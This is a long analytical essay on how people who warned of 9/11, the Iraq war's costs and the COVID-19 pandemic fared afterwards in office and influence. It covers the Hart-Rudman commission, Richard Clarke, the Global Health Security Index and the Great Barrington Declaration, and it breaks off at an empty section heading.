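Many officials warned about terrorism before September 2001, whereas Brooksley Born was almost alone among senior financial regulators in warning about derivatives in 1998. The political scientist Amy Zegart collects the officials' statements in *Spying Blind* (2007). William Cohen, the defence secretary, predicted an attack on American soil in the *Washington Post* in 1999. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told Congress in February 2001 that terrorism was the greatest threat to national security. Because so many people gave the same warning, giving it was weak evidence of special insight. But some of them had also proposed ways to reorganize the government, and after the attacks a few of those proposals were more successful than the people who had made them.

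### What was on record

In 1998 President Clinton and Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, agreed on a broad review of national security. The commission that conducted it is usually named after its co-chairs, the former senators Gary Hart, a Democrat, and Warren Rudman, a Republican. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded*, the commission's 14 members spent two and a half years and $10 million on three reports. In the first, published in September 1999, they wrote that "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers". In the third, released on January 31, 2001, they said a direct attack on Americans at home was likely within 25 years and proposed a National Homeland Security Agency.

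This forecast was not very daring. Islamist terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, killing six people, and Timothy McVeigh had killed 168 in Oklahoma City two years later. Even if such attacks came only once a decade on average, the chance of at least one in 25 years would be more than 90%. The commissioners did expect something worse than the 1993 bombing, but they mostly emphasized nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whereas the hijackers used knives and airliners. A *Los Angeles Times* reporter said afterwards that vague warnings of something bad at some point "don't really tell you a lot", which seems fair.

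L. Paul Bremer, a former ambassador-at-large for counterterrorism, led the National Commission on Terrorism, a smaller commission that reported in June 2000. In *Countering the Changing Threat of International Terrorism* (2000), the commission called American policy "basically on the right track" but its implementation seriously deficient. It wanted clearer rules for FBI investigations of suspected terrorist groups, and it wanted the CIA to scrap its 1995 guidelines, which required officers to get approval from headquarters before recruiting informants suspected of human rights abuses. Bremer was blunter in a speech in February 2001, saying that the new administration was paying no attention to terrorism and would stagger along until there was a major incident.

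Richard Clarke's warnings were more urgent, but they were secret. Clarke coordinated counterterrorism at the White House under Clinton and then George W. Bush. On January 25, 2001, five days after Bush took office, he sent Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, a memo "urgently" asking for a meeting of cabinet-level officials on al-Qaeda. He wanted them to discuss more money for counterterrorism, a response to the bombing of the warship USS *Cole*, and aid for the Northern Alliance, which was fighting the Taliban in Afghanistan. The National Security Archive's *Bush Administration's First Memo on al-Qaeda Declassified* (2005) includes the memo and the later arguments about it.

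Rice's staff sent the matter to a committee of deputies, who considered it over several months along with Pakistani democracy and the Afghan drug trade. Cabinet-level officials did not meet to discuss al-Qaeda until September 4. That day Clarke wrote to Rice again, urging policymakers to imagine the day after an attack had killed hundreds of Americans and to ask what else they could have done.

Clarke's dated memos name the enemy, which Hart and Rudman did not do. But they are not on-record warnings as this report uses the term, because nobody outside the government could read them. The public learned of them only when he and his former colleagues began to argue over who was to blame.

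### Zegart's count of recommendations

Zegart wanted to know whether anybody had acted on the advice available before the attacks. She found twelve unclassified studies of intelligence and counterterrorism from 1991 to 2001, including the Hart-Rudman and Bremer reports, and spent two years tracing what happened to their recommendations. There were 514 in all, of which 340 were about the intelligence agencies. By September 11, 2001, the agencies, the White House and Congress had dealt with those 340 as follows:

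| Result | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully carried out | 35 | 10% |
| Partly carried out | 30 | 9% |
| Carried out to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

Several of the 35 successful recommendations only called for further study of a problem. Of the 340 recommendations, 281 came from studies published in 1998 or earlier, so lack of time does not explain the failures.

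The count has limits, some of which Zegart acknowledges. Politicians sometimes appoint commissions to deflect blame, and some of the proposals look shortsighted today. Her method also counts trivial and vital recommendations equally. Nobody knows what share of a typical commission's recommendations is carried out, so there is no obvious standard for comparison. In an older study, Thomas Wolanin found that the government had acted on an important recommendation from about half of 99 commissions. That test is much easier to pass, because a commission with 40 proposals needs only one success.

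Some readers suggested that Zegart was judging the agencies in hindsight. She replied in a blog post, *9/11* (Zegart, 2007), that 84% of the recommendations dealt with four problems: information sharing, teamwork between agencies, priorities and human spies. Investigators later blamed the same four for the failure to stop the plot. Her figure is a good answer to the charge of picking out whatever now looks prescient, because she counted every recommendation. It is weaker evidence that the studies had correctly diagnosed the problem, because almost any intelligence failure could be blamed on poor teamwork or wrong priorities. The later investigators were also not fully independent of the earlier ones, since Lee Hamilton served on the Hart-Rudman Commission and then as vice-chair of the 9/11 Commission.

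### From a proposed agency to a department

The government did not at first act on some proposals, including Hart-Rudman's homeland security agency. Mac Thornberry, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced a bill to create the agency in March 2001. Committees held hearings, but Congress did nothing more. Only two senators attended a Senate subcommittee hearing in April. Hart and Rudman met Rice, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and Secretary of State Colin Powell that spring, but none of the three committed to anything. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney declined even to be briefed, according to *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of political scientist Jordan Tama's book on commissions.

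After the attacks, many reporters called the commissioners. Senator Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, invited Hart and Rudman to testify, and on October 11, 2001, he introduced a bill to create a cabinet department similar to the one they had recommended. Bush preferred a small White House office. He chose Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania, to run it and coordinate the agencies, but gave him no power to command them.

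The White House was still defending this arrangement the following March. "Creating a Cabinet post doesn't solve anything", Bush's press secretary said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer* (2002). Fleischer argued, reasonably, that more than a dozen agencies had some part in homeland security and no bill in Congress would have moved all of them, so the president would still need a coordinator.

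A separate dispute over Ridge's testimony may have helped change Bush's mind. As a presidential adviser, Ridge refused to testify before congressional committees, which annoyed senators of both parties. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House budget director reportedly said Bush might be interested in a department as a way to end the dispute, because its head would have to testify. Lieberman and Thornberry introduced a larger bill in May. In a televised address on June 6, 2002, Bush (2002) asked Congress for "a single, permanent department". The Senate passed the final bill by 90 votes to 9 in November, and the department opened in January 2003 with Ridge as its first secretary.

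Government Executive's *Homeland security reorganization reflects longstanding concerns* (2002) quotes Frank Hoffman, a former member of the commission's staff, who called Bush's plan "an almost complete endorsement of Hart-Rudman". This is right about the central idea, but the department differed from the proposed agency in several ways:

| | Hart-Rudman's proposal, 2001 | Result |
|---|---|---|
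| Rank | Director with cabinet status | Cabinet department |
| Agencies | Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), Coast Guard, Customs Service and Border Patrol, plus some infrastructure offices | All of these, plus the Secret Service, airport security, most of the immigration service and others, about 22 organizations with 180,000 employees |
| FEMA's role | The base on which to build the agency | One part among many |
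| Oversight | One homeland security committee in each house of Congress | More than 100 committees and subcommittees claiming jurisdiction in 2011–13 |

Congress adopted the proposal to reorganize the executive branch but largely ignored the proposal to reorganize Congress itself. Both houses named a main committee for homeland security, but other committees kept their claims to jurisdiction over it. According to the Annenberg Center, department officials took part in 289 formal hearings in those two years.

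How much credit the commission deserves is disputed. In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Wilson Quarterly, 2011), Tama quotes a congressional aide who told him, "If the commission hadn't existed, the department wouldn't exist." For his book, he studied 51 national security commissions and interviewed 209 people, many of whom had served on them. He found that commissions formed after a disaster or scandal usually had more effect than those formed in quiet times. But some of his evidence comes from asking these people to rate a commission's impact from one to five, and those who spent two years on a report may well overrate its impact.

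Erik Dahl, one of the reviewers, argues more modestly that the commission put the idea "on the shelf", where policymakers could find it when they needed it. His account fits the documents better. Having a proposal ready is one way a warning can lead to influence, and Hart and Rudman had one, but Thornberry and Lieberman turned it into bills and kept reintroducing them. The warning helped mainly by making the old report newsworthy.

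The attacks gave no reason to prefer Hart and Rudman's proposal, because another commission had given the same warning and recommended a different remedy. That commission, led by James Gilmore, the governor of Virginia, wanted a strong coordinator in the White House. Bush first did roughly what Gilmore recommended and then added what Hart and Rudman recommended, and both commissions could claim vindication.

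Tama also argues in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* that commissions persuade politicians more through their bipartisan membership and prestige than through specialized knowledge. If so, Hart-Rudman's influence after 2001 came largely from its two respected former senators, one from each party, and its unanimous report, all of which it had before the attacks.

Rudman later said of the attacks that even if the government had adopted every recommendation at once, "it probably wouldn't have made a difference". The CIA and the FBI, which had held the most useful clues, stayed outside the new department. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, many critics blamed FEMA's poor response partly on its loss of independence. The Hart-Rudman commission had wanted to build the new agency around FEMA, so this loss was not quite a failure of its plan, but any merger carried that risk.

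### What the warners gained

Hart and Rudman mainly gained attention. They gave interviews and testified, and in 2002 they led a task force for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The task force concluded that the country was still unprepared. Hart thought about running for president again but decided against it in 2003. The Obama administration later made him vice-chair of an advisory council on homeland security and then special envoy to Northern Ireland. These posts had little power, and a Democratic president might have appointed him even without the warnings, because he was by then a party elder.

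Rudman got less from the administration of his own party. Senator John McCain and some relatives of the victims wanted him on the 9/11 Commission, but the Republican leaders chose other people, even though his warning had proved right. They may have had reasons unrelated to the warning, since Rudman had a reputation for independence and had supported McCain against Bush in 2000.

Bremer rose furthest. Bush appointed him to an advisory council on homeland security in 2002 and sent him to govern occupied Iraq in May 2003, with the power to issue laws by decree. In December 2004 Bush gave him the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the highest civilian honour in the United States.

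Bremer's warning probably helped only a little in getting him the job in Iraq. He had been a diplomat for more than 20 years and a colleague of Henry Kissinger, and his commission had criticized how officials carried out policy, not the policy itself. When reporters rediscovered his harsher speech in 2004, he said the criticism had been unfair to Bush. His knowledge of terrorism also did not prepare him for Iraq. Soon after arriving, he dissolved the Iraqi army, leaving hundreds of thousands of armed men without jobs. Many officers and historians consider this one of the worst mistakes of the occupation.

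Some of the Bremer commission's proposals also became policy after the attacks. The CIA dropped its 1995 guidelines, and the Patriot Act ordered the government to fully implement a system for tracking foreign students.

Clarke, unlike Bremer, left government after the attacks. He became the president's adviser on cybersecurity a few weeks after them, a job he had asked for earlier that year, and left in early 2003. Rice later said that he left when he did not get the second-highest job in homeland security. She was defending herself against him at the time, but if she was right, he had wanted a higher post after the attacks and did not get it.

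Clarke became famous a year after leaving government. In March 2004 he published *Against All Enemies*, a bestselling memoir in which he accused Bush of neglecting al-Qaeda. That same week he testified to the 9/11 Commission and apologized to the victims' families for the government's failure and his own. Bush was running for re-election on his record against terrorism, so Democrats had a strong reason to publicize Clarke's testimony. Clarke gained attention almost entirely because he was useful in an argument over blame.

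Clarke also came under attack. Mitch McConnell, a Republican leader in the Senate, called him "a man who lacks credibility" and quoted a 2002 press briefing in which Clarke had praised Bush's policy before the attacks. Clarke replied that White House officials are expected to present the president's record favourably in briefings. He was probably right, but the exchange shows that old statements can also be used against a warner who has spent years speaking for an institution.

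Clarke's proposals were largely adopted after the attacks. He told the commission that all the things he had recommended in January 2001 "were done after September 11th", and that he did not understand why they could not have been done in February. But like Rudman, he claimed less for his plan than his admirers did. When Slade Gorton, a Republican commissioner, asked whether there was the remotest chance that adopting his proposals in January would have prevented the attacks, Clarke answered "No". The hijackers' plot was well advanced by then, and nobody had proposed invading Afghanistan.

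Clarke remained a well-known commentator and consultant, and later co-wrote a book about ignored warnings. In 2013 President Obama put him on a five-member panel reviewing government surveillance, but he never again held a post with power over counterterrorism.

The people who had been slower to act mostly kept their jobs or got better ones. Rice became secretary of state in 2005, and her deputy, Stephen Hadley, succeeded her as national security adviser. Tenet had warned about al-Qaeda as forcefully as anyone, but his agency failed to stop it. He stayed until 2004 and received the Medal of Freedom alongside Bremer. Bush's trust in an official after the attacks seems to have mattered much more than whether that official had given warnings beforehand.

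### Who became a terrorism expert

The attacks also created huge demand for people who could explain terrorism to the public. In *Disciplining Terror* (2013), the sociologist Lisa Stampnitzky used interviews, archives and conference records to study how terrorism became a field of expertise. She found that people in the field had never gained control over who could call themselves an expert. Of about 1,800 people who spoke at terrorism conferences between 1972 and 2001, more than four fifths appeared only once. Terrorism studies lacked the licences and agreed training of medicine and law. People entered it from the military, journalism, political science and elsewhere, many of them after September 2001.

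In a field like this, nobody is in a position to check experts' old predictions for the public. Stampnitzky did not test whether people who had given warnings did better than others. But in an open field with sudden demand for experts, a good television manner would probably count for at least as much as a track record.

In *The Fringe Effect*, Christopher Bail (2012) measured which organizations influenced news coverage of Muslims. He collected 1,084 press releases about Muslims from 120 American organizations, and 50,407 newspaper articles and television transcripts from 2001 to 2008. He then used plagiarism-detection software to find passages in the news that resembled the press releases. Most of the organizations spoke favourably of Muslims, but a small number of fringe anti-Muslim groups had an influence on the coverage far out of proportion to their number. Bail attributes this to their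 displays of fear and anger, which journalists amplified. The attention helped these groups raise money and make allies, which moved them towards the mainstream.

Shared wording is a good measure of whether journalists used a press release, but not of whether readers believed it. Bail also left out the organizations' predictions before 2001, so his result fits two explanations. Perhaps some of these groups had been warning about Islamist terrorism for years, and journalists thought the attacks had proved them right. Or perhaps frightened audiences wanted frightening messages, whoever supplied them. Bail's evidence about emotion favours the second explanation, though the first could be partly true.

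The evidence from individual cases is mixed. The journalist Steven Emerson warned in his 1994 television documentary, *Jihad in America*, that Islamist militants were organizing inside the United States. In April 1995, soon after the Oklahoma City bombing, he told viewers that the intent to cause as many casualties as possible was "a Middle Eastern trait", but the bomber turned out to be an American army veteran. NBC employed Emerson as a terrorism analyst after September 2001. His earlier warning very likely helped him, and his false alarm does not seem to have hurt him much.

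Larry Johnson, a former State Department counterterrorism official, published "The Declining Terrorist Threat" in the *New York Times* on July 10, 2001. He too appeared regularly on television after the attacks. Producers evidently valued a former official who could talk about terrorism, even one who had just been badly wrong about it.

### Iraq, where both sides were on record

The Iraq war allows a fairer comparison than most disasters. Hundreds of politicians and experts publicly supported or opposed the invasion before it began in March 2003, so researchers don't have to search for warners afterwards. Congress also took a roll-call vote on authorizing force in October 2002.

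Supporters and opponents of the Iraq war disagreed less about weapons than people now remember. In January 2004 the head of the American search team told Congress that Iraq probably had no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons when the United States invaded. Many opponents had believed it had some. They were right about other things, chiefly the cost of occupying the country and the lack of good evidence that Saddam Hussein was working with al-Qaeda.

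On September 26, 2002, 33 scholars of international relations paid for an advertisement in the *New York Times* under the headline "War with Iraq Is Not in America's National Interest". They thought the war would divert effort from fighting al-Qaeda. They also predicted that the United States would win but would have no plausible exit strategy, because it would have to occupy and police a deeply divided society for many years. American troops stayed until 2011 and returned in 2014, so this was a good forecast, and more specific than Hart and Rudman's.

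The signatories got very few government jobs from it. One of them, Stephen Walt of Harvard, complained in his 2018 book *The Hell of Good Intentions* that nobody had since asked any of them to serve in government or advise a presidential campaign. Walt is not a neutral witness, and most of the 33 were professors who may never have wanted a government job. He and another signatory, John Mearsheimer, published a controversial book about the Israel lobby in 2007, which would have put off many politicians. Thomas Schelling, also a signatory, won the Nobel prize in economics in 2005, but for work on game theory that he had begun in the 1950s.

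In February 2003 a senator asked General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, how many troops an occupation of Iraq would need. Shinseki, who did not oppose the war, said "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers". Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, called such estimates "wildly off the mark". Shinseki retired that June at the end of a normal four-year term, so the story that Rumsfeld fired him for the estimate is wrong, but the Pentagon gave him no further role.

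In 2006 the American commander for the Middle East, John Abizaid, told the Senate that Shinseki had been right. This was perhaps too generous, because the United States never had more than about 170,000 troops in Iraq and nobody can know what several hundred thousand would have achieved. In December 2008 President-elect Barack Obama chose Shinseki to run the Department of Veterans Affairs and said publicly that he had been right about Iraq. Shinseki had lost part of a foot in Vietnam and was well qualified, but the warning clearly added to his appeal. He resigned in 2014 after investigators found that staff at veterans' hospitals had hidden long waits for treatment. As with Bremer, being right about one subject was little evidence of how well he would run something else.

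Obama is the strongest example of someone who gained office after giving a warning. On October 2, 2002, as a state senator in Illinois, he told a rally in Chicago that he opposed "a dumb war" and that even a successful invasion would require an occupation of unknown length and cost. His district was very liberal, so he risked little by saying so. Five years later, the speech helped him greatly against Hillary Clinton, his main rival for the Democratic nomination, who had voted to authorize the war. He used the difference to argue that judgement mattered more than experience. The contest was so close that he might well have lost it without the speech.

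Yet other Democrats who gave the same warning gained little from it. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee and voted against the war, ran for president in 2003 and dropped out before the first primary. Dennis Kucinich led the opposition in the House and ran for president twice, winning very few votes. Obama was a far better campaigner than either of them, and he ran when the war was unpopular, against a chief opponent who had supported it.

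Supporters of the war also reached high office. Of the four people the Democrats nominated for president from 2004 to 2020, three had voted for it: John Kerry, Clinton and Joe Biden. This is not so surprising, since 29 of the 50 Democratic senators had done so. Obama made Biden his vice president and Clinton his secretary of state, and kept Bush's defence secretary, Robert Gates. He had won partly by attacking their judgement on Iraq, but he wanted experienced people with support in the party and the military.

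Republican supporters of the war had mixed fortunes. Wolfowitz became president of the World Bank in 2005 and resigned two years later over a pay rise for his partner. Rumsfeld lost his job in 2006, the day after voters angry about the war gave the Democrats control of Congress. John Bolton, who never stopped defending the invasion, became national security adviser in 2018.

Outside government, Kenneth Pollack wrote an influential book in 2002 arguing for the invasion. Holsti and colleagues note that ten years later he told *Foreign Policy* that leaving Iraq too quickly was Obama's biggest mistake as a wartime president. Pollack had publicly admitted he was wrong about Iraq's weapons, and he knew a great deal about the country. An editor who wanted an informed opinion had some reason to call him, but the 33 scholars had at least as strong a claim to be consulted.

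Voters thus seem to have punished mistakes about Iraq more than editors, think tanks and presidents did, though unevenly. In 2016, having opposed the war was still valuable enough that Donald Trump repeatedly claimed he had. But when the radio host Howard Stern asked him in September 2002 whether he favoured invading Iraq, he answered, "Yeah, I guess so." Trump won the election even though journalists played the recording many times during the campaign.

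## Pandemic warnings and the aftermath of COVID-19

Long before 2020, most of the officials who would have to deal with a pandemic agreed that one was coming. The warnings before COVID-19 therefore resemble those about terrorism before September 2001 more than those in the derivatives dispute, which senior regulators opposed. Several people who had warned of a pandemic were given posts or were listened to in the first year of COVID-19. By late 2026 few of them had any official role, and a physician and economist who became famous for opposing lockdowns was running the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

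### What was on record before the outbreak

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel of health officials and politicians, published *A World at Risk* (2019) on September 18, 2019, about three months before the first reports of an unusual pneumonia in Wuhan. The World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) had set up the board after the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. Its members included Anthony Fauci, who ran the American government's infectious disease institute, and George Gao, who ran China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention. The board asked leaders to take seven urgent actions because a fast-moving airborne pandemic could "kill up to 80 million people", according to an announcement of the same name, *A World at Risk*, by CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines. It also reviewed the advice of earlier panels and found that governments had carried out much of it poorly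 or not at all. The board blamed this on "a cycle of panic and neglect", as reported in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report highlights threat of a respiratory pathogen* (2019).

The board gave no date, and its sponsors were mainly thinking of influenza. In a speech published as WHO's *Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch* (2019), the head of WHO said that pandemic flu kept him awake and that another one was bound to come. This was a safe forecast, since influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and at four a century the chance of at least one in any 15 years is about 45%. The mistake about the virus also mattered. Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

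Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder whose foundation funds much of the world's vaccine work, gave a more specific warning. In February 2017 he told a security conference in Munich that epidemiologists saw a reasonable probability of an outbreak within 10 to 15 years that could kill more than 30 million people in under a year. A pandemic came within three years, though WHO estimates that it caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 combined. Of the fast-moving pandemics since 1918, only the first had killed on this scale. The base rate for such a deadly pandemic over 15 years was therefore nearer 14% than the 45% for any pandemic, so Gates deserves more credit than someone who only expected another flu.

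Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, has warned about epidemics for long enough that some of his warnings have not come true. In 2005 he warned in *Foreign Affairs* of a bird flu pandemic, which has not happened. In 2014 he wrote in the *New York Times* that Ebola might start to spread through the air, which it did not. But on March 10, 2020, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the new coronavirus could kill 480,000 Americans within about seven months. The death toll passed that figure the following February, so the forecast was excellent by the standards of the time. In January 2021 he predicted that within 14 weeks a new variant would cause a surge unlike anything the country had seen, but deaths fell. He usually spoke of what could happen, so no single miss is strong evidence against his judgment, but anyone who had followed him since 2005 would have heard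 several warnings and seen only one catastrophe.

In May 2018 Luciana Borio, a biodefence official on the staff of the National Security Council, told a conference that pandemic flu was the top health security concern. "Are we ready to respond? I fear the answer is no", she said. Within days the national security adviser, John Bolton, merged the council's pandemic directorate into other offices. In a *Wall Street Journal* article on January 28, 2020, Borio, who had by then left government, and Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, urged officials to act at once to prevent an American epidemic.

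The heroes of Michael Lewis's bestseller *The Premonition* (2021) mostly gave their warnings in private. Carter Mecher and Richard Hatchett, two doctors, had helped write the Bush administration's pandemic plan. In late January 2020 Mecher was warning a circle of officials and doctors by email that the outbreak would be bad, while Charity Dean, a senior health official in California, pressed her superiors to prepare. Like Richard Clarke's memos on al-Qaeda, Mecher's emails were dated but not public at the time. Journalists obtained them that April.

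The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research group in Baltimore, taught the same lesson through exercises in which former officials played a government's advisers. In Clade X, held in May 2018, an engineered virus killed 150 million people. In Event 201, held on October 18, 2019, with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, a coronavirus spread from pigs to people and killed 65 million. Event 201 strikingly resembled COVID-19, but the center's staff had used smallpox in exercises in 2001 and 2005, and a coronavirus was an obvious choice after the outbreaks of SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012.

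### The index that ranked the United States first

Six days after Event 201, the same center and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, against an average of 40.2. At a White House briefing on February 26, 2020, President Trump held up a chart of the rankings to show that the country was ready. But COVID-19 went on to kill more than a million Americans, and the death rate was much higher than in most rich countries.

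The Global Health Security Index had reported that no country was fully prepared for a pandemic, and it had ranked the United States 175th for access to health care. But an overall score hides such a weakness, and few people look beyond the score.

Researchers began testing the scores within months. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) found no correlation between the scores and how quickly countries detected the virus or how many people died. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Jamaica and Fiji, which the index had placed among the least prepared, had virtually eliminated the virus by June 2020, according to *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* (2021). The index did not include Taiwan, one of the most successful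 places that year.

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the relationship between preparedness scores and death rates in Britain and the larger European Union countries changed greatly over time. Early in the pandemic, better-prepared countries had higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55.

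Countries that scored higher on the Global Health Security Index (GHSI) may have reported more deaths early in the pandemic partly because they counted them more completely. If the virus kills 1,000 people per million in each of two countries, but the one with better laboratories records 90% of those deaths and the other records 30%, the first appears to have three times the death rate. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022) focuses on uncounted deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) compared reported figures with modelled estimates of the true totals and found that countries with higher scores had more complete data. Age also matters, since high-scoring countries have more old people. In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, several of whom had helped to make the index,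 adjusted for both undercounting and age and found that higher scores went with fewer excess deaths.

These corrections only partly support the index. By July 2021 rich countries had vaccinated many of their old people, so the later correlation may largely reflect who could afford vaccines. The corrections also don't explain why the United States, which ranked at the top and counted its deaths fairly well, still did badly. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries in the *Lancet* in 2022 and found that preparedness scores explained little, while people's trust in their government and in one another was associated with fewer infections. The index mostly measured countries' capacity to respond, and nobody had a good way to measure whether leaders and the public would use that capacity.

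### When a warning looks like guilt

In January 2020 people online found the recordings of Event 201. Viral stories soon claimed that experts had predicted 65 million deaths from the new virus. Snopes checked the claim in *Did Health Experts ‘Predict’ New Coronavirus Could Kill 65 Million People?* On January 24 the organizers replied that they had modelled a fictional pandemic and made no prediction, in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020).

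Others concluded that the organizers had known about the pandemic because they had planned it. A conspiracy film released that August, *Plandemic: Indoctornation*, emphasized the exercise. Some details invited suspicion. George Gao had been one of the players, and the Gates Foundation funded vaccines. The players had also discussed how to counter false rumours on social media, and some viewers later saw this as a rehearsal for censorship.

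Gates became the main target. In March 2020 he wrote on Reddit that people would eventually have digital certificates showing who had recovered or been vaccinated, and within weeks this had become a story about implanted microchips. In a YouGov poll that May, 44% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats said they believed he wanted to use vaccination to implant microchips in people.

Specific warnings normally earn more credit, but to a suspicious listener each accurate detail can make the warner look guiltier, since someone who planned the disaster would also have known it. In that case, a vaguer warning would have been safer for the warner.

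Bayes' rule shows why the exercise did not make a plot likely. Suppose that anyone plotting to release a coronavirus would certainly rehearse it in public first, an assumption that favors the theory, and that innocent planners had a one in ten chance of choosing a coronavirus that year. The exercise then multiplies the odds of a plot by ten, raising a chance of one in a million to one in 100,000. People who found the exercise damning either started with a much higher estimate or did not consider how often innocent planners run such exercises.

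Some suspicion of pandemic warners had a stronger basis. Peter Daszak's organization, EcoHealth Alliance, had warned for years that bat coronaviruses could infect people, and it passed American grant money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology to study them. If the COVID-19 virus escaped from a laboratory, research justified by the danger of a pandemic may have caused one. In January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely than a natural one, but with low confidence. That month the US health department barred Daszak from federal funding for five years over failures to oversee and report the work. It is reasonable, then, to ask what a warner does for a living, but Daszak's case has no bearing on the pandemic exercise held in a New York hotel.

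### Jobs, money and a new office, 2020 to 2024

Within days of winning the 2020 election, Joe Biden announced a COVID-19 advisory board that included Osterholm and Borio. Two days later Osterholm suggested paying people to stay at home for four to six weeks, and the incoming administration distanced itself from the idea.

The board closed when Biden took office, and its three co-chairs all received government roles. Vivek Murthy became surgeon general, a post he had held under Barack Obama, and David Kessler, who had run the FDA in the 1990s, became chief science officer of the pandemic response. Osterholm and Borio did not join the administration, though neither is known to have wanted a post. In January 2022 they and four other former members published articles in a medical journal urging Biden to change his strategy and plan for living with the virus, which suggests that they did not have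 easy access to him.

Beth Cameron led the White House pandemic directorate under Obama, and in March 2020 she published an article headlined "I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it." Biden restored the directorate in January 2021 and put her back in charge of it for about a year. Her warning probably helped, but she was already the obvious person for the job and her party had just won the election. She had also helped lead the index that ranked the United States first, but this did not visibly hurt her career.

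In November 2019, before the pandemic, a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had recommended restoring the directorate. Congress went further in 2022 and created a permanent White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The office had about 20 staff at one point and coordinated the response to bird flu, according to Goodman's *As bird flu continues to spread*. Its first director was Paul Friedrichs, a retired general and military surgeon who was not known for any warning.

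Those who had warned of a pandemic had also asked for money, and they mostly failed to get it. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests and surveillance. In March 2022 it asked for $88 billion over five years, less than 2% of what Congress had by then approved for COVID-19 relief. Congress passed neither plan, but modestly increased funding for existing programmes.

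Congress also did not create an inquiry like the 9/11 Commission. Philip Zelikow, who had directed that commission, gathered 34 specialists to write a private report, published as a book in 2023. Osterholm, Hatchett, Mecher and Dean all took part. Nobody had to answer the group's questions, whereas Brooksley Born had been able to question Alan Greenspan under oath.

People who had warned of a pandemic gained attention more easily than authority. Osterholm's podcast found a large audience, and Lewis's book made Dean and Mecher famous. The main honours went to people who had fought the virus rather than those who had foreseen it. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, for example, won the Nobel prize in 2023 for work that made the mRNA vaccines possible.

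### The lockdown critics' own warnings

Opponents of lockdowns also say they were right in advance, and they can cite documents older than COVID-19. In 2006 Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication of smallpox, wrote a paper with Thomas Inglesby, Jennifer Nuzzo and Tara O'Toole opposing large-scale quarantine and long school closures in an influenza pandemic. They thought communities cope best when an epidemic disrupts normal life least, and were arguing against the kind of plan Mecher and Hatchett were then writing. In its 2019 influenza guidance, WHO advised against quarantining exposed people or closing borders in any circumstances.

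The people who had warned of a pandemic had never agreed on the remedy. Inglesby and Nuzzo both worked at the Hopkins center in 2020, and both supported social distancing that year. But in February Nuzzo told Congress that travel bans would do little good because the virus was "spreading too quickly and too silently", as HSToday reported. She was right about the spread, but Australia and New Zealand soon closed their borders and had very few deaths before vaccines arrived. Being islands helped them, and they acted much more thoroughly than the United States.

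The best-known statement of the critics' case is the Great Barrington Declaration of October 4, 2020. Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard wrote that lockdowns were causing missed cancer screenings, lower childhood vaccination and worse mental health, and that keeping children out of school was a grave injustice. They proposed "focused protection", which meant shielding old and vulnerable people while everyone else lived normally and built immunity through infection. Four days later Francis Collins, then NIH director, called them "fringe epidemiologists" in an email to Fauci and asked for a "quick and devastating published take down" of the declaration's premises.

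The critics were right about schools, or at least much closer than the officials who kept them shut into 2021. The 2022 national tests showed the largest fall in American pupils' mathematics scores since the tests began in 1990. Sweden, which kept schools open for younger children, found no comparable loss in reading, and its excess deaths from 2020 to 2022 were among the lowest in Europe. The critics had warned of a particular harm on a recorded date, and some of them were insulted and lost invitations as a result.

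The Great Barrington Declaration's wider plan looks worse. Britain and the United States began vaccinating within about ten weeks of the declaration, so under the plan many people infected that autumn would have died shortly before they could have been vaccinated. The declaration said little about how to shield old people who live with younger relatives. Its plan also relied on immunity to end the epidemic, but later variants reinfected people in large numbers.

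The critics' records before and after the declaration were also mixed. In March 2020, Bhattacharya and a colleague suggested in the *Wall Street Journal* that the epidemic might kill 20,000 or 40,000 Americans instead of two million. That May, Gupta said the British epidemic was on its way out. In February 2021, Martin Makary, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins, wrote that COVID-19 would be mostly gone by April. All three claims were specific and wrong. Osterholm's estimate, also from March 2020, was far more accurate. By this measure, the critics were better at judging the harm of pandemic restrictions than the danger of the disease.

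### Who held power from 2025

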